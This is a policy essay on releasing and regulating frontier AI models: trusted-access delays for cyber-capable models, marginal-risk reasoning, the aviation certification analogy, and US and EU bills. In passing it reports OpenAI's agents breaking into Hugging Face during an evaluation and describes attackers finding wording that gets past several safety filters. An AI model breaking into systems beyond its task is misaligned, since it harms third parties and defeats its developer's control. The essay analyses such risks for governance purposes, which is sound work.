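Suppose a developer finishes testing a closed model on 1 January and gives it only to vetted defenders. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, model E would match it between the start of May and the start of August. If defenders needed one month to find the most serious flaws, two to repair them and three to get the repairs installed, they would finish at the end of June. That would leave them a month to spare if the lag were seven months, but if it were four, E would arrive when the repairs were ready but many computers still lacked them.

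Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so the defenders had a head start of about four months. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos.

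Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restriction worked and that a competitor's release was dangerous. Irregular's separate tests support part of their account. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the newest closed models.

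The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, and a flaw remains useful to attackers until people install the fix. A published fix can also help attackers by showing where the flaw is. In an October 2026 study listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with early access therefore need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, as well as find more flaws.

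The annual harm estimates by Anterola and colleagues for public and trusted access allow a rough estimate of the delay's value. For a model like Mythos Preview, four months of trusted access instead of public access would avoid about $22.5 billion of harm, and seven months about $39 billion. Their uncertainty alone about the total cost of cybercrime means the four-month figure could be anywhere from $4.5 billion to $45 billion. The calculation also assumes that criminals would make full use of the model from the first day, which is unlikely.

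Once E's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw them. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing, and a delay like this is a developer's last chance to decide against release. Anyone deciding whether to release a model like E should therefore consider what it could do with tools that appear in the year after release, since those tools will work with copies people have already downloaded.

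Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with a step the model sometimes gets right, but not with one it can never do.

### The argument over marginal risk

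If criminals can download an equally capable model, a developer that restricts its own may inconvenience legitimate users while preventing very little harm. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied this argument to Mythos Preview in June. He thought nobody could still keep powerful offensive abilities from malicious users, and he understood the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to believe the same.

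The open models of June 2026 were not equally capable, however. CAISI, NIST's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. Kimi K3's results in July showed a similar gap. Uren's argument became stronger when GLM-5.3 arrived in August, but defenders had had their head start by then. A developer that relies on marginal risk should have to show that the free model performs as well on the dangerous task itself, because models with similar overall scores could differ greatly on that task.

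The argument can also lead several developers to cause harm together that none could justify causing alone. Imagine five developers whose models could each help criminals carry out 100 extra attacks. Criminals need only one good model, so publishing all five might lead to 110 extra attacks. Each developer could truthfully say that withholding its own model would prevent only two or three attacks, but if all five had withheld their models, there would have been no extra attacks. Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one company's weaker standards put pressure on the others to match them. Stelling and colleagues share this concern, and found that several of the twelve developers they studied measure risk relative to competitors.

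OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains such a clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

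These conditions prevent a developer from dropping its safeguards secretly or entirely. But if every developer adopted the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. The condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because each developer would judge its own contribution separately, as in the example of the five models.

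Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The February 2026 policy went further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anterola and colleagues quote the policy's description of safety as "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind also warns in its framework that its measures will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection.

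Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since a careful developer that stops may leave less careful ones to build the most advanced systems. But in a close race, when competition makes caution most difficult, several companies could each lack a significant lead, and under the exception none of them would have to pause.

Supporters of open models also argue that releasing them helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the same systems could stop millions more attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both may be right about different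 defenders, because most hospitals, unlike Hugging Face, don't have engineers who can start using a new model during an attack.

### Moving a capability down a class

A developer should also be able to relax a restriction. Defenders may have fixed the flaws that a model could exploit, a larger trial may have found no meaningful uplift, or the original fear may have been wrong.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known example. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman,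 Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

The nine months gave researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. They don't show whether OpenAI's fears were wrong, because misuse of text is hard to observe and the smaller versions may have been less useful to propagandists than the full one. Two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so by November withholding the original would have achieved little. OpenAI could therefore have been right to release the full model even if it was as dangerous as the company had feared.

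An equally clear case is hard to find among recent frontier models. Anthropic had left open the possibility of removing Claude Opus 4's precautionary safeguards, but its later models became more capable. The closest recent examples are changes to whole categories of risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, choosing to handle it through other policies, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Neither change was a finding that a tested model had become safe, and Anthropic's models were becoming much better at cyberattacks.

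Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a weaker standard unless developers publish a record of changes and the reasons for them. When a model moves down a class, the developer should record whether the test result, the baseline or the defences changed, and include the evidence. Claims about defences need particular care because a published repair doesn't protect everyone immediately. If half of a software firm's customers haven't installed it, the model can still help someone attack those customers.

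The developer can then widen access gradually, from vetted users to everyone on the public service, and watch for misuse at each stage. If it finds any, it can restrict access again. It should publish the weights only after these stages.

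## How far the comparison with aviation holds

Developers mostly test their own models and decide for themselves whether to release them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that this should change for the most powerful models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. An outside tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

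Anthropic previously campaigned mainly for transparency laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the most serious ones. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and compares AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He adds that later systems may be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft, and would then need stricter controls.

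### How regulators certify an aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design. It has to show through analysis, ground tests and flights that the design meets the regulator's standards. Much of the analysis concerns what happens when something fails. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance document on the systems of large aircraft, sorts failure conditions by severity. The more severe the effect, the less often it may happen:

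| Severity | Typical effect | Expected frequency | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Several times among a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times among all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of the type | 1 in 1 billion |

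European regulators use the same limit for catastrophic failures, according to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company. The International Federation of Airworthiness says regulators derived the limit from a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided that target among them.

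Suppose airliners fly 50 million hours in a year. One failure condition at the limit would cause 50 million × 10^-9 = 0.05 accidents a year, or one every 20 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, they would cause five accidents a year, so most must be well below the limit for the fleet to be safe.

Engineers calculate a new design's failure rate from the reliability of its parts, because no manufacturer can fly it for a billion hours to check. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The FAA also tells engineers to assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. It expects the numbers to supplement engineering judgement.

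The regulator's work continues after certification. Airlines have to carry out scheduled maintenance and report defects, and the FAA can order every owner to repair a part or stop flying the aircraft. After a crash, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates the cause. Because it doesn't certify aircraft, it can criticise the FAA's decisions without criticising its own. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a fuller version of Amodei's proposal, would make developers report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, but the duties it sets out for developers don't provide for a separate investigator.

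### Exempting aircraft by weight

Aviation regulators also have a simple way to exempt low-risk craft. In the United States, a powered ultralight with one seat and an empty weight under 254 pounds (115 kilograms) needs no certificate, and its pilot needs no licence. The rules also limit its speed and fuel, restrict it to recreation and keep it away from crowded areas.

The UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) advised the FAA to require registration of drones weighing more than 250 grams. According to IEEE Spectrum, the task force began with a study that found that an object carrying 80 joules has a 30 per cent chance of killing someone it hits on the head. A 250-gram object moving at 25 metres a second carries about 78 joules. The task force then estimated how often drones fail and how crowded the ground below might be, and calculated a risk of less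 than one death per 20 million flight hours. The FAA adopted the 250-gram threshold in December 2015.

Weight is still an imperfect measure of risk. The law firm Kaplan Kirsch notes that the task force considered people on the ground but not collisions with other aircraft. *Measuring UAS Risks* (Werfelman, 2017) reports a European finding that a 1.5-kilogram drone could severely damage a large aircraft cruising above 10,000 feet, but would do less harm at a lower altitude and speed. AVweb's *FAA Drone Recommendations Released* reports that a task force member from the Academy of Model Aeronautics objected that weight should be only one of several factors. The task force preferred a rule that drone owners could easily follow.

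AI has no measure that tracks potential harm as well as weight does for drones. Physics determines how hard a 250-gram drone can hit, and that will not change in twenty years. The relationship between training compute and ability is not fixed, so compute can help regulators choose which general models to test, but low compute is a poor reason to exempt one.

A limit on what a product lets its users do is a closer equivalent. Like the ultralight rules, the earlier screen for low-risk AI systems combines several such limits. An assessor has to check that these limits work, which is harder than weighing a drone.

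### Where a model differs from an aircraft

Certification mainly protects passengers from accidents. The FAA guidance covers lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of external events excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Aviation deals with attackers largely through other measures, such as passenger screening, locked cockpit doors and background checks. For AI, the closest equivalents are user vetting and account monitoring, so a regulator who copied only the certification process would leave out much of the protection against misuse.

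Amodei's proposal covers some of this, since developers would have to protect their models' weights and test their own security. Aviation engineers have also begun to consider attackers during design, and the FAA guidance lists industry standards for protecting aircraft from electronic tampering. Certification can therefore still be useful despite deliberate misuse, but testers have to measure how well safeguards resist people trying to defeat them.

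The comparison works better for loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did something their developer had not intended, as in an accident. But Khan (2026), analysing a separate OpenAI proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no agreed way to measure this risk, or to measure cyber abilities and help with biological weapons. An AI tester may therefore have to defend the method of measurement first, whereas an aircraft engineer can look up how often a type of pump fails.

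An aircraft also has a defined job. The FAA guidance defines a failure as an event after which a part "no longer functions as intended". An AI model that helps a criminal write ransomware may be working just as well as when it helps a hospital repair its software. Defenders of the aviation approach can reply that a regulator doesn't need to describe everything a model can do, because the proposal names only four risks. The short list makes the regulator's task manageable, but testers could miss a danger outside it. Anthropic expects to revise the list as it learns more about what models can do.

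Aircraft designs change slowly, and manufacturers need approval for major changes. AI developers may change a model, its tools or its filters several times a year. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish new test results when a model was materially more capable than its predecessors or had materially weaker safeguards. It would also report on the risks of all its models at least every six months. These rules cover the developer's own changes, but an outsider can write better agent software for a model without anyone's permission. In aviation, a workshop needs approval to fit a different engine to an aircraft.

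Regulators can find every airliner because each one has a registration and an operator. A closed model is even easier to take out of service, because it runs on servers the developer controls. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan site, reports that the company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning.

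Airlines are better prepared for a sudden stop than organizations that depend on AI models. When bad data disrupted US radar and radio links in November 2026, more than 3,500 aircraft landed safely over four hours under standing procedures, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. A regulator with the power to withdraw an AI model would need similar plans for hospitals and other customers that depend on the model.

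A government can't reverse the release of an open-weight model, so any mandatory test would have to come before publication. Aviation regulators can refuse entry to a foreign aircraft, but a person can download a foreign model in private.

The failure rate is the hardest part of aviation to copy, because aircraft parts fail through wear, while attackers deliberately look for weaknesses and share what they find. Suppose a developer uses two filters, each of which misses 1 harmful request in 1,000. If the misses were independent, only 1 harmful request in a million would get past both. But an attacker could search for wording that defeats both filters and then use it repeatedly.

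To account for failures with a common cause, engineers following the FAA guidance must treat any set of failures as a single failure unless they can show that the failures are independent. By that standard, two filters with the same weakness count as one safeguard. An AI regulator could adopt this rule without knowing any failure rates, and require that no single trick can get past every safeguard.

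Aviation regulators worked without such numbers for decades. The US government issued its first type certificate in 1927, but the FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures only in 1982. Before that, engineers relied on simpler rules, including the one about single failures. AI regulators could start the same way and add numbers later. However, early aviation regulators learned from frequent crashes that each killed a limited number of people. Regulators trying to prevent biological attacks can't rely on learning that way, because a single attack could kill far more people.

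### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the design well and the agency has limited staff. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed how badly this delegation can go wrong.

In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The lower class required less analysis and allowed the system to depend on one sensor. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA's certification engineers didn't know about the change. A House committee concluded in 2020 that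 Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". Congress tightened the rules on delegation later that year.

The one-in-a-billion limit gave no protection because Boeing had put the failure in the wrong class. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by wrongly deciding that a model falls just short of a threshold, especially if the threshold is vaguely worded. The outside tester might then assess the safeguards against the wrong level of danger.

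Amodei would let a government agency or approved private firms do the testing. Anthropic's framework recognises that developers may go "evaluator shopping", or look for the firm that asks the least of them. It suggests that officials rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would also see unredacted reports and could publish their disagreements. These measures would help with independence, but the MCAS case suggests that developers should also have to tell evaluators about any important change between the test and the release.

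Closer checks can also be slow. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified another version of the aircraft, the 737 MAX 7, in August 2026 after more than eight years. US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy cited such delays and foreign competition when he called for faster approvals.

### The "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, makes the same complaint about Amodei's plan. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line to be tested. Sacks also said that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take years to approve new products, and that China would win if the United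 States adopted such a system.

Eight years would be far too long for a model that its developer may replace within months. The delay depends on whether a developer must wait for approval, and Amodei's essay is stricter about this than his company's framework. The essay proposes blocking models that don't meet the standard, while the framework doesn't seem to require approval before every release. Under the framework, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and lawmakers could require it to go to court first. Khan explains that under OpenAI's proposal, the government would have to test each model before release, but the developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency might then have little effect.

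Laboratory trials are slow, but a regulator could let developers release a model with stronger safeguards in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

On competition with China, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks pointed to a Chinese model's first place in a ranking of web-design code. That is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, because the model was far behind leading US models at writing exploits. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than US ones, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These examples show that a country can regulate and still compete, but not how much a particular delay would weaken its competitive position.

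Sacks also accuses Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which means shaping rules to benefit the company that has to follow them. He first made this charge in October 2025, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The analyst Holger Mueller voiced a similar suspicion in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). He said the plan looked like a market leader's attempt to "freeze the market", but conceded that this was difficult to prove.

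Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and exempt smaller ones. This answers only part of the objection, because a start-up loses its exemption when it grows large enough to compete at the frontier. Khan describes the tests in OpenAI's proposal as a "tollbooth" at that point. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, but restaurants are cheap to open. Large airliners are a closer comparison, and Boeing and Airbus dominate that market. Airliners would be enormously expensive to build even without certification, and frontier models are enormously expensive to train, so rules are probably not the main barrier to newcomers, though they could add to it. Public or pooled funding for evaluators, which Anthropic suggests, might reduce a new competitor's costs.

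Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has chosen strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. The threat of lawsuits encourages developers to be careful without making them wait for an official. It works less well for very large harms, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that testing has to come first because nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards. Governments can use both methods. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that had followed the testing rules could still be sued.

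After the November 2026 midterm elections, Sacks also warned of censorship, predicting that officials would refuse to approve models until developers dealt with "disinformation" and unwelcome opinions. Amodei's plan tries to prevent this by limiting the government's power to the four risks, and Anthropic's framework adds fast appeals to a court. Such limits matter because officials already have blunter powers, as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic received no specific reasons for that order.

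### Drugs, pathogens and nuclear materials

Drug approval is a better comparison than aviation for some of the evidence. A drug company compares patients who receive a new drug with similar patients who don't, much as an uplift trial compares people with and without access to a model. Regulators also weigh the benefits against the harms, and can approve a useful drug despite serious side effects. Some drug rules address misuse directly: US law places drugs such as opioids in schedules based on their medical use and potential for abuse, and patients can get many of them only through a doctor. A developer that offers advanced cyber tools only to vetted defenders restricts access in a similar way.

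The usual objection is again delay. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants agencies to speed this up as AI produces more and better candidates. He sees no contradiction with his plan for AI models, because he thinks AI itself brings new dangers that appear quickly, while the drugs it helps design may become safer and more predictable.

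Controls on pathogens are a closer comparison for biological misuse than aviation is, because governments designed them partly to stop deliberate attacks. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents and toxins must register, store them securely and keep records, and the government checks the people who work with them. Trusted access is similar and has the same main weakness, which is that an approved person can still misuse the access. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory who had authorised access to the bacteria.

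The same US rules exempt small amounts of some toxins, much as aviation rules exempt light drones. They don't exempt small amounts of living agents, because a tiny sample can reproduce. Model weights are more like living agents in this respect. Limiting downloads of a dangerous model to a few people gives little protection if any of them can share copies with everyone else.

Nuclear controls are stricter still. Governments keep weapons material away from almost everyone, and international inspectors check how much civilian facilities hold. Their job is easier because the material is scarce and difficult to make. *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better guide for AI, because states restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI is already part of daily life. That is a good argument against controlling every model as strictly as nuclear material, but it is much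 weaker for a future model that could help people cause mass deaths.

Amodei mentions severe biological risks as one possible reason for tougher rules, since attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders. He doesn't say which test result should trigger those rules. Governments would need to choose a capability threshold in advance and apply it during development, while the weights are still on the developer's servers.

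## Who makes the decision: developers, auditors or governments

Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that could be the developer, a licensed outside verifier, a government tester or a court. Sometimes the decision has to be made against the developer's wishes.

| Who decides | Evidence they see | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under its own policy | Its models, test results and user records | Delay, restrict or cancel a release | OpenAI classing Astra as Critical |
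| A licensed outside verifier | Whatever the law or a contract makes the developer share | Usually report to a regulator | FRONTIER Act |
| A government tester | The model and classified information about attackers | Anything from advice to a veto, depending on the law | US review of 2026 |
| A court | What the government and the developer present | Issue a binding order | Anthropic's draft bill |

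A law can give both auditors and government a role. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a private verifier could report a danger and a court could then block the model.

### The US review of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government would also help choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a previous draft allowed 90 days, and that an early version would have made the review mandatory.

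The review applies only to a "covered frontier model". Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber abilities. The order doesn't say what score or ability would qualify a model, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the term is left undefined. Because only cyber abilities count, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be reviewed if it was poor at hacking.

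The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but the government soon used other powers. In June, the Commerce Department relied on export controls, not the voluntary review, to issue an order on foreign access, which led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The department later rescinded its June order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 19 days.

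On 26 June, OpenAI and Anthropic limited new models to government-approved customers. This stage lasted two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes that nobody published the criteria for choosing the customers. She thinks the developers probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. A legally voluntary review can still be hard to refuse, particularly for a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's models.

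The order gave officials until 1 August to design the review. An official told CBS News that they had finished (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose the rules or say who had seen them or when companies would use them. CBS News made the same complaint in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing. The White House doesn't seem to have published them since, so a new developer still can't look up whether its model would qualify.

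In September the White House tried a lighter approach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Each company promised four things:

- internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
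- an independent board committee to receive the reports

The accord is voluntary and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

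It is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline. Under the accord, the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection operate properly, so a company could pass the audit even if it had put a model in the wrong class, much as Boeing put the MCAS failure in the wrong category.

### Four bills before Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider, as well as a private draft from Anthropic. Representative Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, so far without her Republican co-author. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

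| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or verifies | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Developers, with reviews by registered outside evaluators |
| Approval needed before release? | No | Yes | Must meet government standards | No |
| Who can stop a model | The government | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
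| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Some give way |

Some details of the FRONTIER Act are available only for the July version. Under that version, verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the government at least twice a year, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article that supports the bill. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for breaking the bill's publication and reporting rules at $1 million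 per violation per day. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. OpenAI had already openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

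Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and again before release. A check only on public releases would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in its own evaluation. The SAFE AI Act might not have covered them either, if a model under test doesn't yet count as in use.

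The draft would also let officials limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of the research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

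That emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind frontier models, they would match the frontier models available when the law passed within four to seven months. Most of the law's measures would then still be about a year away.

Anthropic's draft sets the narrowest conditions for stopping a model. According to Baker Botts, the model must pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind. Only the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the draft would bar every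 other federal agency from suspending it.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could still veto a bill.

### Powers and duties already in law

The EU already has some of the powers that these bills would create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, require access to a model through an API or to its source code, and test the model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

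The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion. But a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so an order to withdraw an open-weight model would come too late to recall copies that people had already downloaded.

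US states mostly require developers to disclose information:

- California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, has similar rules but allows 72 hours for incident reports.
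- Illinois also requires safety audits.

California added a process for validating AI auditors this autumn, according to Crowell & Moring. Without such a process, anyone could claim to be an auditor, and a requirement to hire one would accomplish little.

IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the liability caps in the three states' laws at $1 million to $3 million. At $1 million per violation per day, a developer would reach the top of that range in three days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the states' laws also differ from the Great American AI Act, the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, in how they define a critical safety incident. The states' definitions generally require actual harm, while the draft's did not. A rule that requires harm could miss a model's attack on a hospital that failed only because a technician noticed it, even though officials would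 want to know about it.

Technology companies want a single national standard in place of these state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on new state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

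Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are more protective. It may not be obvious whether a state law qualifies, for example if it required faster incident reports but no audits.

### Conflicts of interest

A developer knows its model better than anyone, but it also earns money by releasing it. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff cites profit as a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. He also thinks companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors. Developers sometimes act against their commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra before it had proof of danger. But the public knows about that decision mainly because OpenAI chose to announce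 it.

Outside verifiers don't sell the model, but they have a reason to keep developers happy if developers choose and pay them. Assigning verifiers to developers at random, as Anthropic suggested in its June framework, would help. The regulator that licenses verifiers could also give several of them the same model and investigate any that were consistently more lenient.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA decides which models qualify for review, but it also gathers foreign intelligence and may want to use the same models itself. It could therefore have a reason to delay a public release to keep an advantage over other countries. A civilian agency such as CAISI would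 be better placed to make the decision, with the NSA supplying evidence.

### Secret evidence

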